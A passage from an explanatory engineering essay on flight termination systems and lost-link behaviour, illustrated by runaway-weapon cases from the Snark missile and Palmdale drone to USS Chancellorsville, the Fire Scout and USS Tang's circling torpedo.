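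Officials also asked Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico to send up fighters, but these took off too late to catch the missile. The military had asked for a missile that could fly at 600 mph, according to Brookings' *Snark cruise missile*. If this one was flying at that speed, a 650 mph fighter starting 50 miles behind would have needed an hour to draw level, by then 650 miles from its base. The last reports placed the Snark off the coast of Venezuela, heading south-east towards the Amazon.

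Nobody has established where the Snark came down. *SM-62 Snark*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, states that a farmer found the missile in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983. Anderson treats reports that it was found as unproven. He estimates that it had fuel for about 2,450 miles, and one reported site, in the state of Maranhão, is 2,800 miles from Cape Canaveral. His estimate assumes a normal fuel load, so it makes that site unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

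The Air Force still found that the destruct system had too little voltage to switch to its emergency battery, according to Anderson, who cites the records of the post-flight analysis. Switching required a minimum voltage from the main electrical supply, and the voltage on the missile's bus bar, the conductor that distributes that supply, had dropped below it. Northrop's later Snarks had a second power bus to prevent a repeat.

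We have this official finding only secondhand, and the analysts had no wreck to examine. But it does explain why four stations in different places, with different transmitters, all failed in the same way. A weak signal or a badly aimed antenna would not explain that.

### Common-cause failure

The emergency battery was meant to take over if the main supply failed, but switching to it required power from that supply. A designer can avoid this by using the main voltage to hold a spring-loaded contact open, so that when the voltage drops, the spring closes the contact and connects the battery. A simpler design runs the termination system from its own battery throughout the flight, so no changeover is needed.

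The Snark's supply voltage sagged to a level too low to work one particular switch, but the missile kept flying. A test that simply disconnects the power may miss a fault that appears only within a narrow band of low voltage. For the electronics in a modern termination system, the Range Commanders Council tells analysts to consider out-of-tolerance voltages as well as a supply that is either on or off.

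The low voltage may also have caused the drift and the loss of steering. CSIS lists the flight among incidents in which the Snark's guidance was faulty or lost power, but doesn't specify which. If the low voltage did cause them, a single fault removed both control of the missile and the means of stopping it. Either way, the low voltage was a common-cause failure within the destruct system, because it disabled the normal power supply and the backup together.

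It also cancelled the advantage of having several stations. Suppose that each of the four had a 10 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own, such as a weak signal. If those were the only reasons, all four would fail together once in 10,000 flights. Now add a chance of one in 100 that a fault on the missile blocks every command, whoever sends it. With c for the chance of the shared fault, p for the chance that a single attempt fails for its own reasons, and n for the number of attempts:

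chance that every attempt fails = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With these invented figures, the chance of failure is 0.0101, or about one in 100, which is about a hundred times the figure calculated from the number of stations alone. A fifth or a tenth station would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. The only way to improve the result much is to reduce c, as the second power bus on later Snarks did. How much it reduced c depends on what fed the two buses. If both drew on one generator, a failure of that generator would have cut power to both.

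### Independence and redundancy under RCC 319

RCC 319 now rules out the Snark's arrangement. It requires a flight termination system to work whatever else on the vehicle has failed, with primary power independent of the vehicle's other systems. No single failure may disable the termination system, which usually means building two complete paths, each with its own battery, cables and connectors.

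The two paths also need physical separation, because an exploding engine or a missile breaking up can destroy neighbouring boxes together. Engineers mount the duplicates as far apart as the vehicle allows, on opposite sides if possible, and point them in different directions so that a shock does not hit both at the same angle. The council allows the two paths to share passive parts such as an antenna. They may also share the explosive charge if the range's safety staff approve and a separate detonator sets it off from each end.

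Some systems terminate the flight automatically if the voltage stays below a set level for longer than a set time. That level has to be above the lowest voltage at which the termination equipment still works, and the set time has to be half the longest interruption the equipment can tolerate. If a unit can tolerate only one millisecond, for example, the system must act after half a millisecond. A Snark with this device would have destroyed itself when its voltage began to sag, before the drop could disable the destruct system. However, a bad battery can also destroy a missile that is flying normally, and the project has to accept that risk in advance. Termination on loss of signal is the same principle applied to the radio link.

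Another design, the autonomous flight termination system, moves the decision on board. It compares the missile's position with limits loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the missile crosses them, behaves erratically or starts to break up. It needs no radio command and loses no time to human reaction. But it cannot respond to situations its limits do not cover, and it depends on position data. The council therefore requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, and requires two independent organisations to check the limits for each mission. An autonomous system may replace the radio command only with specific approval for that mission, vehicle and range.

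These requirements apply only on test ranges, and only when the range's safety office has decided that a vehicle needs a termination system. Ranges adapt the standard to each programme and can grant waivers. Small missiles may fly without physically separate duplicates if the range approves, and a system approved under an earlier edition can usually stay in use unchanged. Anyone judging a particular stop therefore needs the adapted version and the list of waivers, because quite different hardware can be described as complying with RCC 319.

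### One failure in a thousand

The standard also requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. NASA set the same goal for the shuttle boosters. A reliability of 0.999 means that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system just short of that reliability should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests.

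Suppose that a manufacturer tried to prove this by firing complete systems and counting failures. If each trial succeeds with probability R, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is Rⁿ. The manufacturer has to run enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent for a system that is exactly on the borderline:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The manufacturer therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4,740. Lower targets require far fewer trials.

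| Reliability to be shown at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

At one a day, the trials in the last row would take more than eight years, and each realistic trial would destroy a missile. The Snark had made 61 test flights before the one that escaped. Even if the range had triggered the destruct system on all 61 and it had worked every time, that record would have supported a reliability of only about 0.95.

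Redundancy can reduce the number of tests needed, but only if the paths fail independently. Two identical paths then need a reliability of only about 0.968 each, because the chance that both fail is 0.032 × 0.032, or roughly one in 1,000. A tester can show 0.968 with 94 trials on single paths instead of 2,995 on the whole system. If a shared fault disables both paths once in 500 flights, however, the system misses its target however good each path is, and no number of tests on single paths will reveal it.

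Much of the evidence therefore has to come from outside whole-system trials. The Range Commanders Council treats the reliability requirement as met when a system complies with the council's rules on design, component testing and preflight checks. Engineers test components for margin, meaning strength beyond what flight is expected to require, because this takes far fewer samples than counting rare failures. They subject sample parts to shocks at twice the highest level expected in flight. They also put them through three times as many heating and cooling cycles as the units that will fly, over a wider range of temperatures. A part that survives has some margin, but the test does not measure how often it will fail.

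Before launch, the crew also runs commands through the assembled system, powered by its flight batteries and with simulators in place of the detonators. This can catch a loose connector or a flat battery that no test of the design would show.

Analysis is the main defence against shared faults. Engineers trace what would happen if one pin in a connector bent and touched its neighbour. They look for sneak circuits, which are unintended electrical paths that can block or trigger a command even when every component works normally. They also have to list the single faults in other systems that could disable the termination system. For the Snark, that list should have included a fault in the bus bar.

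The resulting figure is a prediction that can include only the faults someone thought of, and for electronic parts it relies on a Defense Department handbook from 1991. It also covers only the equipment on board. An older launch rule from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, set a separate requirement of the same 0.999 reliability for the ground equipment that sends the command. If the onboard and ground equipment each just meet that target and fail independently, the complete path from console to charge works about 998 times in 1,000. Neither figure includes the chance that the officer hesitates or misreads the screen.

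### Shooting it down

Less than four months before the Snark escaped, the American military had tried to shoot down a runaway drone over California. On the morning of 16 August 1956, the Navy launched a target drone from Point Mugu, on the coast north-west of Los Angeles. It was a Grumman Hellcat, a propeller-driven Second World War fighter that the Navy had converted to fly by radio control. *The Battle of Palmdale*, by the X-Hunters, enthusiasts who search for aircraft wrecks, gives the take-off time as 11:34. The controllers soon found that the drone did not respond. It turned away from the open ocean ahead and climbed south-east towards Los Angeles.

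Two Air Force Scorpion jets went after it. They carried unguided 2.75-inch rockets in pods of 52, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the historian Peter Merlin, who counted 208 rockets fired and no hits. That is four full pods, so the jets had fired everything they had. Many modern accounts rely on Merlin's research, but a 1956 newspaper headline reprinted by the Santa Barbara Independent already gave the figure of 208.

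*The Battle of Palmdale* (2024), a popular history article from Amusing Planet, blames the misses on a malfunction in the jets' fire-control system. It says a mechanism meant to disarm the rockets if they missed and slowed down also failed. The second claim is credible because the rockets set fire to brush and oil sumps, and the flames came within 300 feet of an explosives plant. The Santa Barbara Independent reports that the fires burned 1,000 acres and occupied 500 firefighters for two days, but killed nobody. Rockets also fell on the town of Palmdale as the Hellcat drone passed overhead. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert.

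The drone was unarmed, and the attempt to stop it did far more damage than its crash. Nobody could have known this would happen when the drone turned towards Los Angeles, where a crash on a crowded street might have killed dozens of people. The later salvos are harder to defend. By Merlin's figures, each jet fired 32 rockets and then 30 in the last two salvos, so the crews fired 124 more explosive rockets over inhabited country after the first attack had missed. A crew in that position has to compare the likely harm from one crashing aircraft with the likely harm from all the rounds that miss, which rises with each salvo.

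RCC 319 now requires a crewed aircraft converted into a target to carry a termination system that is independent of the radio link used to fly it. If that system has only one path, the radio link must provide a second way to end the flight, but it must not be able to override the first. Either method must leave the aircraft unable to glide, so that it falls inside an area the range has already cleared.

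An interception in Afghanistan on 13 September 2009 went much better. The target was a Reaper, a large American drone flown by satellite link from the United States. *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a statement U.S. Air Forces Central issued that day, reported that operators had lost control of the drone during a combat mission. A drone that loses its link should follow its programmed lost-link behaviour, but this one stayed on course to leave Afghan airspace. According to the statement, a crewed aircraft then "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. It hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

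A fuller account came out the following year, when *The New York Times* reported on Pentagon documents published by WikiLeaks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* summarises that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that its controllers had tried repeatedly to regain command. As a last resort, an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield fired one heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, which knocked out the engine. At the last minute the controller regained the link and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain.

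The two versions are compatible. The missile ended the powered flight, and the operator then used the restored link to choose where the wreck would fall. It is unclear why the link came back. The second version changes the lesson, because it means the controllers were right to keep trying to restore the link after the fighter had taken off. Procedures for such an emergency should tell operators to keep trying until the machine is on the ground.

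| Machine | Time available | Means at hand | Harm on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverer X, 1960 | Under a minute | A working termination system | Debris up to 11 miles from the launch site |
| Snark, 1956 | About four hours, if it flew at 600 mph until its fuel ran out | Destruct signals from four stations; fighters that took off too late | Unknown |
| Hellcat, 1956 | Until its fuel ran out | Two jets with 208 unguided rockets | 1,000 acres burned; no deaths |
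| Reaper, 2009 | Until it reached the Tajik border | One fighter with guided missiles, then the restored link | No civilian injuries or damage reported |

The crew with the least time succeeded because their means of stopping the rocket was already on board. The Snark's controllers had hours, but they spent the early part of the flight sending commands that the missile could not carry out, and the fighters started too late. An interception therefore needs a deadline, calculated backwards from the time the weapon would reach the boundary. If a drone flying at 200 mph is 100 miles from a border, it will cross in 30 minutes. If fighters need ten minutes to take off and 15 to reach it, the commander has five minutes to give the order, and has to give it while the operators are still trying to restore the link.

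An interceptor's weapons matter as much as the warning its crew gets. One guided missile stopped the Reaper, while the Scorpion crews fired 208 unguided rockets at an old propeller aircraft, missed it and started fires. Location mattered too, because the F-15E crew attacked over empty mountains and the Scorpion crews fired over farms, oil wells and a town. Before a test begins, a range that plans to rely on interceptors should arm them with guided weapons, have them ready to take off and mark the areas where they may fire. Even then, they can fire only if the machine flies over one of those areas while they are within reach, whereas a charge on board can end the flight before the machine leaves the range.

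## Keeping the control link, and what the machine does without it

Few drones that lose contact with their operators need a destruct charge or a fighter to stop them. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* calls losing contact routine, because an uncrewed aircraft without instructions normally circles until its operators restore the link, usually soon afterwards. Accidents happen when the operators do not realise that the machine has stopped responding to commands, or when it does not carry out its lost-link behaviour.

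### How a link fails and what the operator sees

A control link has two parts that can fail separately. The command link carries orders to the machine, and the return link brings back pictures, position and instrument readings. If only the command link fails, the operator still has a clear live picture, but the machine does not respond to orders. If only the return link fails, the screen freezes or goes blank, although the machine may still be carrying out every order.

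Jamming often cuts the link in only one direction. A jammer blocks a receiver by drowning out the signal, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. If a jammer is one mile from a drone and an equally powerful control transmitter is 50 miles away, the jamming arrives 2,500 times stronger than the commands. If the return link uses another frequency, the operator still gets a clear picture. Interference from ordinary transmitters tends to be patchier, so only some messages get through.

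An overloaded network delays messages before it starts to lose them. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where messages arrive at random and take varying times to send, the average delay is:

delay = average time to send one message ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the fraction of the network's capacity in use. If a message takes 10 milliseconds to send, the delay is 20 milliseconds at half load, 100 milliseconds at 90 per cent and one second at 99 per cent. Above 100 per cent, the queue keeps growing. A wrong configuration can overload the network with unnecessary messages, or send commands to the wrong address while every radio works normally.

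| Fault | What the screen shows | What the operator may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | A picture that breaks up, and commands that work at the second attempt | A nuisance that will pass |
| Overloaded network | A smooth picture that is seconds old | A sluggish machine |
| Wrong configuration | Normal status lights, but commands that fail unpredictably | The operator's own mistake |
| Command link lost | A live picture of a machine that does not obey | A steering fault |
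| Return link lost | A frozen or blank picture | A crash |

A designer can make all of these faults visible with one measurement. The machine sends back each command it accepts, with the time, and the display shows how long the operator has been waiting for the latest acknowledgement. If the wait exceeds a second or two, the operator knows something is wrong with the link, even if the picture looks normal.

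The machine also has to detect the failure itself. Designers commonly have it measure the time since the last valid message and start its lost-link behaviour after a set limit. Suppose the ground station sends ten messages a second and interference destroys one in ten at random. With a limit of half a second, five losses in a row would trigger the lost-link behaviour about once every three hours. With a limit of one second, the ten losses in a row needed to trigger it would occur about once in 35 years. Real interference comes in bursts, so the limit usually has to be longer, which means the machine travels further before it reacts.

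The designer also has to choose which messages reset the timer. If any message resets it, a machine that still receives routine time signals may never detect that steering commands have stopped.

### USS Chancellorsville, 16 November 2013

The cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* was testing new software for Aegis, its radar and weapon-control system, off Point Mugu, California. A control team ashore launched BQM-74 target drones towards the ship so that the crew could practise tracking them. The BQM-74 is a jet about 13 feet long that weighs 455 pounds and carries no warhead. According to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the team ordered one drone to turn away, but the command had no effect and the drone flew into the cruiser's side.

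The Navy completed its investigation report on 28 March 2014, according to USNI News, and later released a redacted version. Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on a blog critical of the Navy, quotes the report's main technical findings. The shore control system was misconfigured, which greatly increased the number of messages on its network and made the system unstable. The investigators also noted that the system operated in a congested radio band, where interference could make drones hard to control.

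The first fault alone could have blocked the turn, because an urgent command may wait behind hundreds of unimportant messages if the network gives them all equal priority. A designer can give safety commands higher priority, but that does not help if the whole system is unstable. The command to turn away therefore also needs a path that bypasses the network.

The control team's system had failed or behaved abnormally several times that day, but the team launched the drones anyway and did not tell the ship about the problems. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that he questioned the team's ability to keep serving his ships. He also found that almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence in the system" had slowed their reactions.

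#### An inbound track that looked normal

The crew had learned from earlier runs that a drone could appear to keep coming after it had turned away, which the report describes as coasting. A commenter on Navy Matters who identified himself as a retired systems engineer wrote that tracking software is designed on the assumption that an incoming missile will keep coming. If the target suddenly reverses course, he wrote, the software may lose it and keep showing where it would have been at its previous speed and heading. He had not worked on Aegis, but his explanation fits what the crew had seen.

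On this occasion the track was accurate, because the drone had not turned. Real and coasting tracks evidently looked similar enough for the crew to mistake a real one for a coasting one. The blog suggests replacing the symbol for a lost target with an expanding circle that shows everywhere the target could be. The circle's radius would be the target's speed multiplied by the time since the radar last detected it. A crew that saw a normal symbol would then know that the radar was still following a real object.

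#### The time available

The drone's top speed is 515 knots. At that speed, it would have covered the last two nautical miles to the ship in 14 seconds:

2 ÷ 515 × 3,600 ≈ 14 seconds

At 400 knots, the same distance would have taken 18 seconds.

The two-mile distance matters because, according to the report, many people in the fleet believed that using the ship's Phalanx gun to shoot down a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would seriously damage the ship with fragments. A crew that believed this had to decide before the drone came that close. The investigators recommended analysis and simulation to measure the real risk. Even if the belief is correct, fragments would probably do less damage than an intact drone full of fuel.

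The gun's operator received a "recommend fire" alert. He called it out in the combat information centre, the compartment from which the crew fights the ship, but did not repeat it over the internal communications net. Only the captain and two other officers could approve the shot. One of them, the air warfare coordinator, heard the call but did not act on it. The exercise script had no step for checking whether a drone was still approaching after its planned turn, or for firing the gun at it.

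The drone hit the ship at 13:14:00, and the test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later. NBC San Diego says that people on board failed to issue this alert, while a blog reader says that the ship was waiting for Point Mugu to give it. Either way, the people expected to give the warning did not recognise the danger before the drone hit.

At top speed, the drone had crossed the two-mile line 31 seconds before the call. With the same people and the same delays, the planned turn would have had to be 4.4 nautical miles farther from the ship for the warning to come as the drone reached that line.

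Harris blamed the ship as well as the control team, writing that the captain had failed to use everything available to protect it. Some of the blog's readers object that a ship on a test range should not fire without the range's clearance, because stray rounds could hit another vessel. That explains why the officers hesitated, but according to a passage of the report quoted in the same discussion, the captain had the duty and the means to defend his ship. Claims Journal (2014) reports that the Navy took administrative action against the captain and three of his crew, and that he finished his tour in command.

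The drone tore a three-foot hole in the hull and sprayed fuel through the ship's main computer room. Navy Times (2015) reports that the crew put out the fire within about 15 minutes and that a sailor who helped fight it had second-degree burns on his hand and arm. The damage cost about $30 million. In 1983, a target drone hit the frigate *Antrim* and killed a civilian.

#### Aiming to miss

In the *Chancellorsville* test, the drone had to receive a command to miss. A safer arrangement makes a miss the default. Before launch, the operators can program the drone to turn away at a set point whether or not the link works, or they can aim it to one side of the ship. From ten nautical miles away, aiming less than six degrees off the direct line is enough to make the drone pass about a mile from the ship.

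Flying a drone past a ship tests the ship's defences less realistically than flying it straight at the ship. If the test needs a direct approach, engineers can program the drone to turn away unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. A network fault that blocks commands would then cause the turn instead of preventing it.

### The Fire Scout over Maryland, 2 August 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed Navy helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds. One was about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland when its operators lost contact, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Its program should have taken it back to the airfield to land, according to a Navy officer quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

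Accounts differ on how long the operators had no control. A Navy spokesman gave about 20 minutes in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, but ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30, and Security Magazine attributes a half-hour figure to Navy spokesmen. The distance flown, 23 miles, fits both figures, because it implies a speed of 69 mph over 20 minutes or 46 mph over 30, and a helicopter can easily fly at either. The Fire Scout came no closer than 40 miles to the capital. If it had continued straight towards the city, it would have arrived after another 35 minutes at the higher speed or 52 at the lower.

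That was long enough for commanders to consider shooting it down. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was responsible for US air defence, described the choice in Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). Commanders could let it run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a field, or attack it and risk hitting people below. His command was about to send F-16 fighters when the operators regained control, but he said afterwards that it had not been close to firing.

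#### A command at the wrong moment

The Navy blamed a software fault. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The helicopter abandoned the routine and flew off on its own course. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first, sometimes by milliseconds.

A race condition can go undetected through many hours of flying. The Fire Scout fleet had logged more than 1,000 hours, and CBS News quotes the Navy spokesman as saying that nothing similar had happened before. Suppose the software is vulnerable for the first tenth of a second after it registers a lost link, and the operator sends one command at a random moment in the first ten seconds. Only one loss in 100 would expose the fault. A tester who only switches off the transmitter would never find it, because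 no command would arrive during that tenth of a second.

Designers can keep a stray message from cancelling the lost-link routine. Once the routine starts, the machine should continue it until the link has worked without interruption for a set time and the operator has deliberately taken control. If the link fails again during the handover, the machine should return to the routine.

The Navy grounded all six aircraft, corrected the software and restricted how operators could fly the helicopter. It expected to resume flights about a month after the incident.

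#### The second control station

The operators recovered the Fire Scout by switching to another ground control station. This worked because the helicopter could still receive and obey commands, so the problem was in the first station or its radio path. Switching stations cannot fix a fault on board, such as the one that kept the Snark from responding to its four stations.

The second station needs its own antenna, power supply and computers. If both stations run through the same network, an overload like the one that made the control system at Point Mugu unstable would disable both. The second crew also needs the aircraft's current position, route and codes in advance, because looking for them may use up the remaining time.

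Transferring control between operators carries its own risk. If the first operator's throttle is at cruising power and the second's is at idle, the aircraft may slow down as soon as control transfers. The second console should therefore display the current settings and be unable to take command until its own controls match them. Only one station should be able to command the aircraft at a time, and there should be a clear rule for when the first station can no longer give up control. For example, the second station can take control after a set period of silence from the first, and the aircraft can then reject the first station's commands.

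### Aircraft that went silent

On 13 May 2009 an MQ-1 Predator drone, flown by a squadron based in Nevada, lost its return link over a combat zone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) says the crew could not restore the link and the aircraft never returned to base. Nobody found a crash site. The investigators ruled out bad weather, icing, the aircrew, lack of fuel and poor maintenance, but could not determine the cause.

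Two explanations fit these facts. The Predator may have broken up or lost all its electrical power, which would have cut the return link and caused the crash at the same moment. Or the link may have failed first, and the aircraft did not carry out its programmed return. The two explanations call for different remedies, but without the wreck the investigators could not tell which was right.

A small beacon with its own battery and antenna might have settled the question by continuing to transmit the aircraft's position after the main link failed. A similar device helped on the Fire Scout. Its transponder (a radio that identifies an aircraft to air-traffic control) kept working and sent the code for lost communications, so controllers knew what the helicopter was and could keep other aircraft away from it.

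On 31 January 2017, soldiers in Arizona lost contact with an RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound Army reconnaissance drone. DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL* (2017) reports that they launched it on a training mission at 5:16 pm and lost contact almost immediately. They searched the area and found nothing. According to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*, the Army concluded that the drone had probably crashed nearby and disintegrated. Nine days later a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver.

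The Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the Air Force that analyses radar data after crashes, traced the drone in radar records for five hours and ten minutes, by which time it had flown about 400 miles. Stars and Stripes adds the remaining distance to where the drone landed and gets 632 miles. DSIAC's figure of 623 miles looks like the same number with two digits reversed.

Fortune (2017) expressed surprise that a drone with a normal range of 77 miles could fly so far. That figure is probably the distance from the ground station within which soldiers can control the aircraft, since its fuel lasts much longer. The radar track gives an average speed of 77 mph, so flying 632 miles would have taken a little over eight hours. Officials told CBS News that a Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, so the drone seems to have flown until its fuel was almost or completely gone.

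The Shadow should have returned to its launch site, and nobody has publicly explained why it did not. Flying's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* notes that neither the Army nor Textron, the manufacturer, had commented. Contact failed so soon after launch that the aircraft may not yet have had a valid position to return to. The crew can remove that doubt in any drone by loading the lost-link plan before take-off and having the aircraft read it back.

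The Army's mistake was to treat a blank screen as evidence of a crash. Until someone finds the wreck, the safe assumption is that a silent aircraft is still flying. The area it could have reached grows with time:

search radius = speed × time since contact, up to the limit of its fuel

The Shadow could have been 77 miles away after one hour and more than 600 miles away after eight. If it had been armed, the soldiers would have had to warn air-traffic controllers across several states within minutes, instead of searching the ground near the runway.

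### Choosing the lost-link behaviour

An armed machine needs separate instructions for what to do with its weapons and where to go if it loses its control link. It should make the weapons safe first. Scharre's "fail-safe" rule still allows an attack on a target that people approved beforehand, but this approval may be out of date. If an approved vehicle drives into a crowded market after the link fails, nobody can cancel the attack. The strictest rule blocks all firing until the operator regains control and approves the target again.

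Movement is a harder problem, because no choice is safe everywhere.

| Behaviour | In its favour | When it is dangerous for an armed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The owner gets the machine back, and the enemy doesn't | It crosses a town or arrives over its own side with loaded weapons and nobody in control |
| Circle | It stays in a known area while the operators restore the link | It remains above people until its fuel runs out |
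| Land or halt | It cannot travel any farther | It comes down among civilians, or where an enemy can take its weapons |
| Carry on | An enemy cannot end the mission merely by jamming | The mission includes an attack that someone needs to cancel |
| Destroy itself | It cannot travel far, and there is little to capture | The wreckage or an unexploded warhead falls on people |

Returning to base usually saves the aircraft, but it depends on working navigation and a correct home position, which changes if the aircraft flew from a moving ship. A straight line home may also cross a border or a city, so the crew should load a route and check it before take-off. The return can also fail to start, as it did with the Fire Scout and the Shadow. The Reaper that an F-15E shot at over Afghanistan in 2009 did not follow its lost-link programme either.

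Circling suits brief interruptions. The machine must leave enough fuel for whatever comes next:

circling time = fuel endurance − time to fly home − reserve

If a drone loses its control link 150 miles from base with four hours of fuel left, it needs an hour and a half to fly home at 100 mph. It can circle for two hours and still get back with half an hour of fuel in reserve. But if an enemy is jamming the area, circling keeps the drone within the jammer's range. Flying back to the last point where the link worked gives the operators a better chance of regaining control.

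Landing at once is practical for a helicopter over open ground, but an aeroplane needs a runway or a parachute. A ground robot can stop where it is, but it should also lock its gun, because a stationary robot can still shoot. A stopped robot may also block a road, or soldiers may have to go out under fire to recover it.

If drones return home when they lose their control link, an enemy can turn them back by jamming it. This is the best military argument for letting them continue the mission, but it has little force on a test range or a training flight. In combat, a drone can be allowed to continue reconnaissance but never an attack. If it does continue an attack, it needs the same limits as a weapon built without a link.

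Self-destruction is usually a poor response when the only fault is a lost link, because links fail often. If one flight in 100 loses contact long enough to trigger it, a fleet making 1,000 flights would lose ten aircraft. The Air Force valued the lost Predator at $3.9 million, so ten such drones would be worth $39 million, and many of them would have regained contact by themselves. Self-destruction is better suited to a missile on a cleared range, because the missile moves fast and its owners do not expect to reuse it.

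These behaviours work best in sequence. An armed drone can make its weapons safe as soon as the link fails, circle for a set time, fly home by a checked route, and come down in a chosen empty area if it still has no contact when it arrives. The crew should choose the times and places for each mission, since a plan that suits an empty desert could kill people near a city.

But a sequence that runs entirely in the flight computer can fail at the first step, as it did on the Fire Scout. An armed drone therefore also needs a separate autonomous termination system, like those used on test ranges, that can end the flight at a set boundary regardless of why the return failed. Such a system, with a boundary 77 miles from the launch site, would have brought the Shadow down after about an hour instead of eight. The boundary has to enclose land where a falling aircraft is unlikely to hurt anyone, and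 for flights over populated country there may be no such boundary.

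## Limits built into weapons that cannot be called back

Lost-link behaviour applies only to machines that normally have a link. Weapons such as the HARM missile have none after launch, so any stop must be built in beforehand. The designer picks a quantity that the weapon can measure by itself, such as time since launch, distance run, position, depth or angle turned. When the measurement passes a set value, a switch stops the motor, or disarms or detonates the warhead.

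Like the autonomous termination systems on test ranges, a built-in limit can respond only to situations its designer foresaw, but it acts without waiting for a person. That matters with torpedoes, because a faulty one can return within seconds to the vessel that fired it.

### USS *Tang*, 24 October 1944

Most torpedoes of the Second World War steered by a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that kept pointing the same way while the torpedo turned around it. According to Amusing Planet (2019), a torpedo normally ran straight for a short distance, turned to the bearing the crew had set before firing, then straightened out. If the rudder jammed or the gyroscope gave a false reference, the torpedo might never straighten out, and a full circle would bring it back to where it started.

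On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine *Tang* had two torpedoes left to finish off a crippled Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The crew first spent about an hour checking both torpedoes. According to the Navy's damage report, archived by ibiblio as *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, they pulled each one partly out of its tube, inspected the gyroscope and saw that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first torpedo ran straight. The second should have too, but it curved sharply left as soon as it was out of the tube.

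The men on the bridge could follow the torpedo's glowing wake and knew almost immediately that something was wrong. *Tang* went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit near the stern about 20 seconds after firing, and the submarine sank within moments. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang I (SS-306)* records nine survivors, all of whom spent the rest of the war in Japanese prison camps.

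At its rated speed of 29 knots, the torpedo covered about 326 yards in 20 seconds. If that distance was one full circle, the circle was 104 yards across and ended where the bow had been at the moment of firing. At six knots, *Tang* would have moved forward 203 feet in that time, leaving the rear third of her 312-foot hull still to pass that point. The burst of speed carried her somewhat further, but she would have needed to average a little over nine knots for her stern to clear the point. This reconstruction is consistent with the damage report, according to which the manoeuvre only caused the torpedo to strike farther aft.

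The captain wrote his part of the account from memory after about a year as a prisoner. Nobody knows whether the rudder or the gyroscope failed, because the explosion destroyed the torpedo. The account is still good evidence of how little time the crew had, since they noticed the fault at once and reacted correctly but were too late.

#### An armed warhead 97 yards away

The torpedo did have a built-in limit. A small propeller in its nose, turned by the water flowing past, armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. This should have kept the warhead harmless near the submarine. But the propeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled through the water, and on a curved path that is much more than its distance from the submarine. On a circle of circumference C, after a run of length s:

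distance from the launch point = (C ÷ π) × sin(180° × s ÷ C)

With C at 326 yards and s at 200, the warhead armed itself 97 yards from where it had started, eight seconds before it hit.

With a longer arming distance, say 350 yards, the torpedo would have come back unarmed, and *Tang* could still have made her earlier attacks that night, the closest of which were at 600 to 700 yards. But a rudder that jams at a smaller angle produces a wider circle, which requires a longer arming distance. A circle 200 yards across is 628 yards round, and an arming distance longer than that would have ruled out the closest shots.

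### Limiting the turn

Limiting how far a torpedo can turn works whatever the size of its turning circle. A torpedo that never points more than 90 degrees away from its launch direction never travels backwards, so it cannot return to the tube. *Tang*'s last torpedo would have passed 90 degrees after about five seconds and 82 yards, long before its warhead armed.

The switch that stops the motor at that point should also lock the exploder, because the torpedo coasts and the water keeps turning the arming propeller. Crews sometimes need a torpedo to turn more than 90 degrees to reach its target. For those shots, the switch has to measure how far the torpedo has strayed from its intended course, so it protects the submarine only if someone has entered that course correctly.

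The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing an anti-circular-run device when the damage report appeared. ibiblio's text cites evidence that a circling torpedo had also sunk USS *Tullibee*, like *Tang*, on 26 March 1944. Amusing Planet counts at least 30 circular runs by American submarine torpedoes during the war, but it dates the loss of *Tullibee* four months too late, so its count needs better support.

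An essay on post-war torpedoes at NavWeaps describes the Mark 35, which had a feature to stop it turning back on the ship that launched it. The torpedo was also designed to circle while searching for a submarine, so a switch that stopped every long turn would have prevented that search. One solution is to apply the turning limit only on the way to the search area and rely on other limits after that.

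#### The switch that needed the gyroscope

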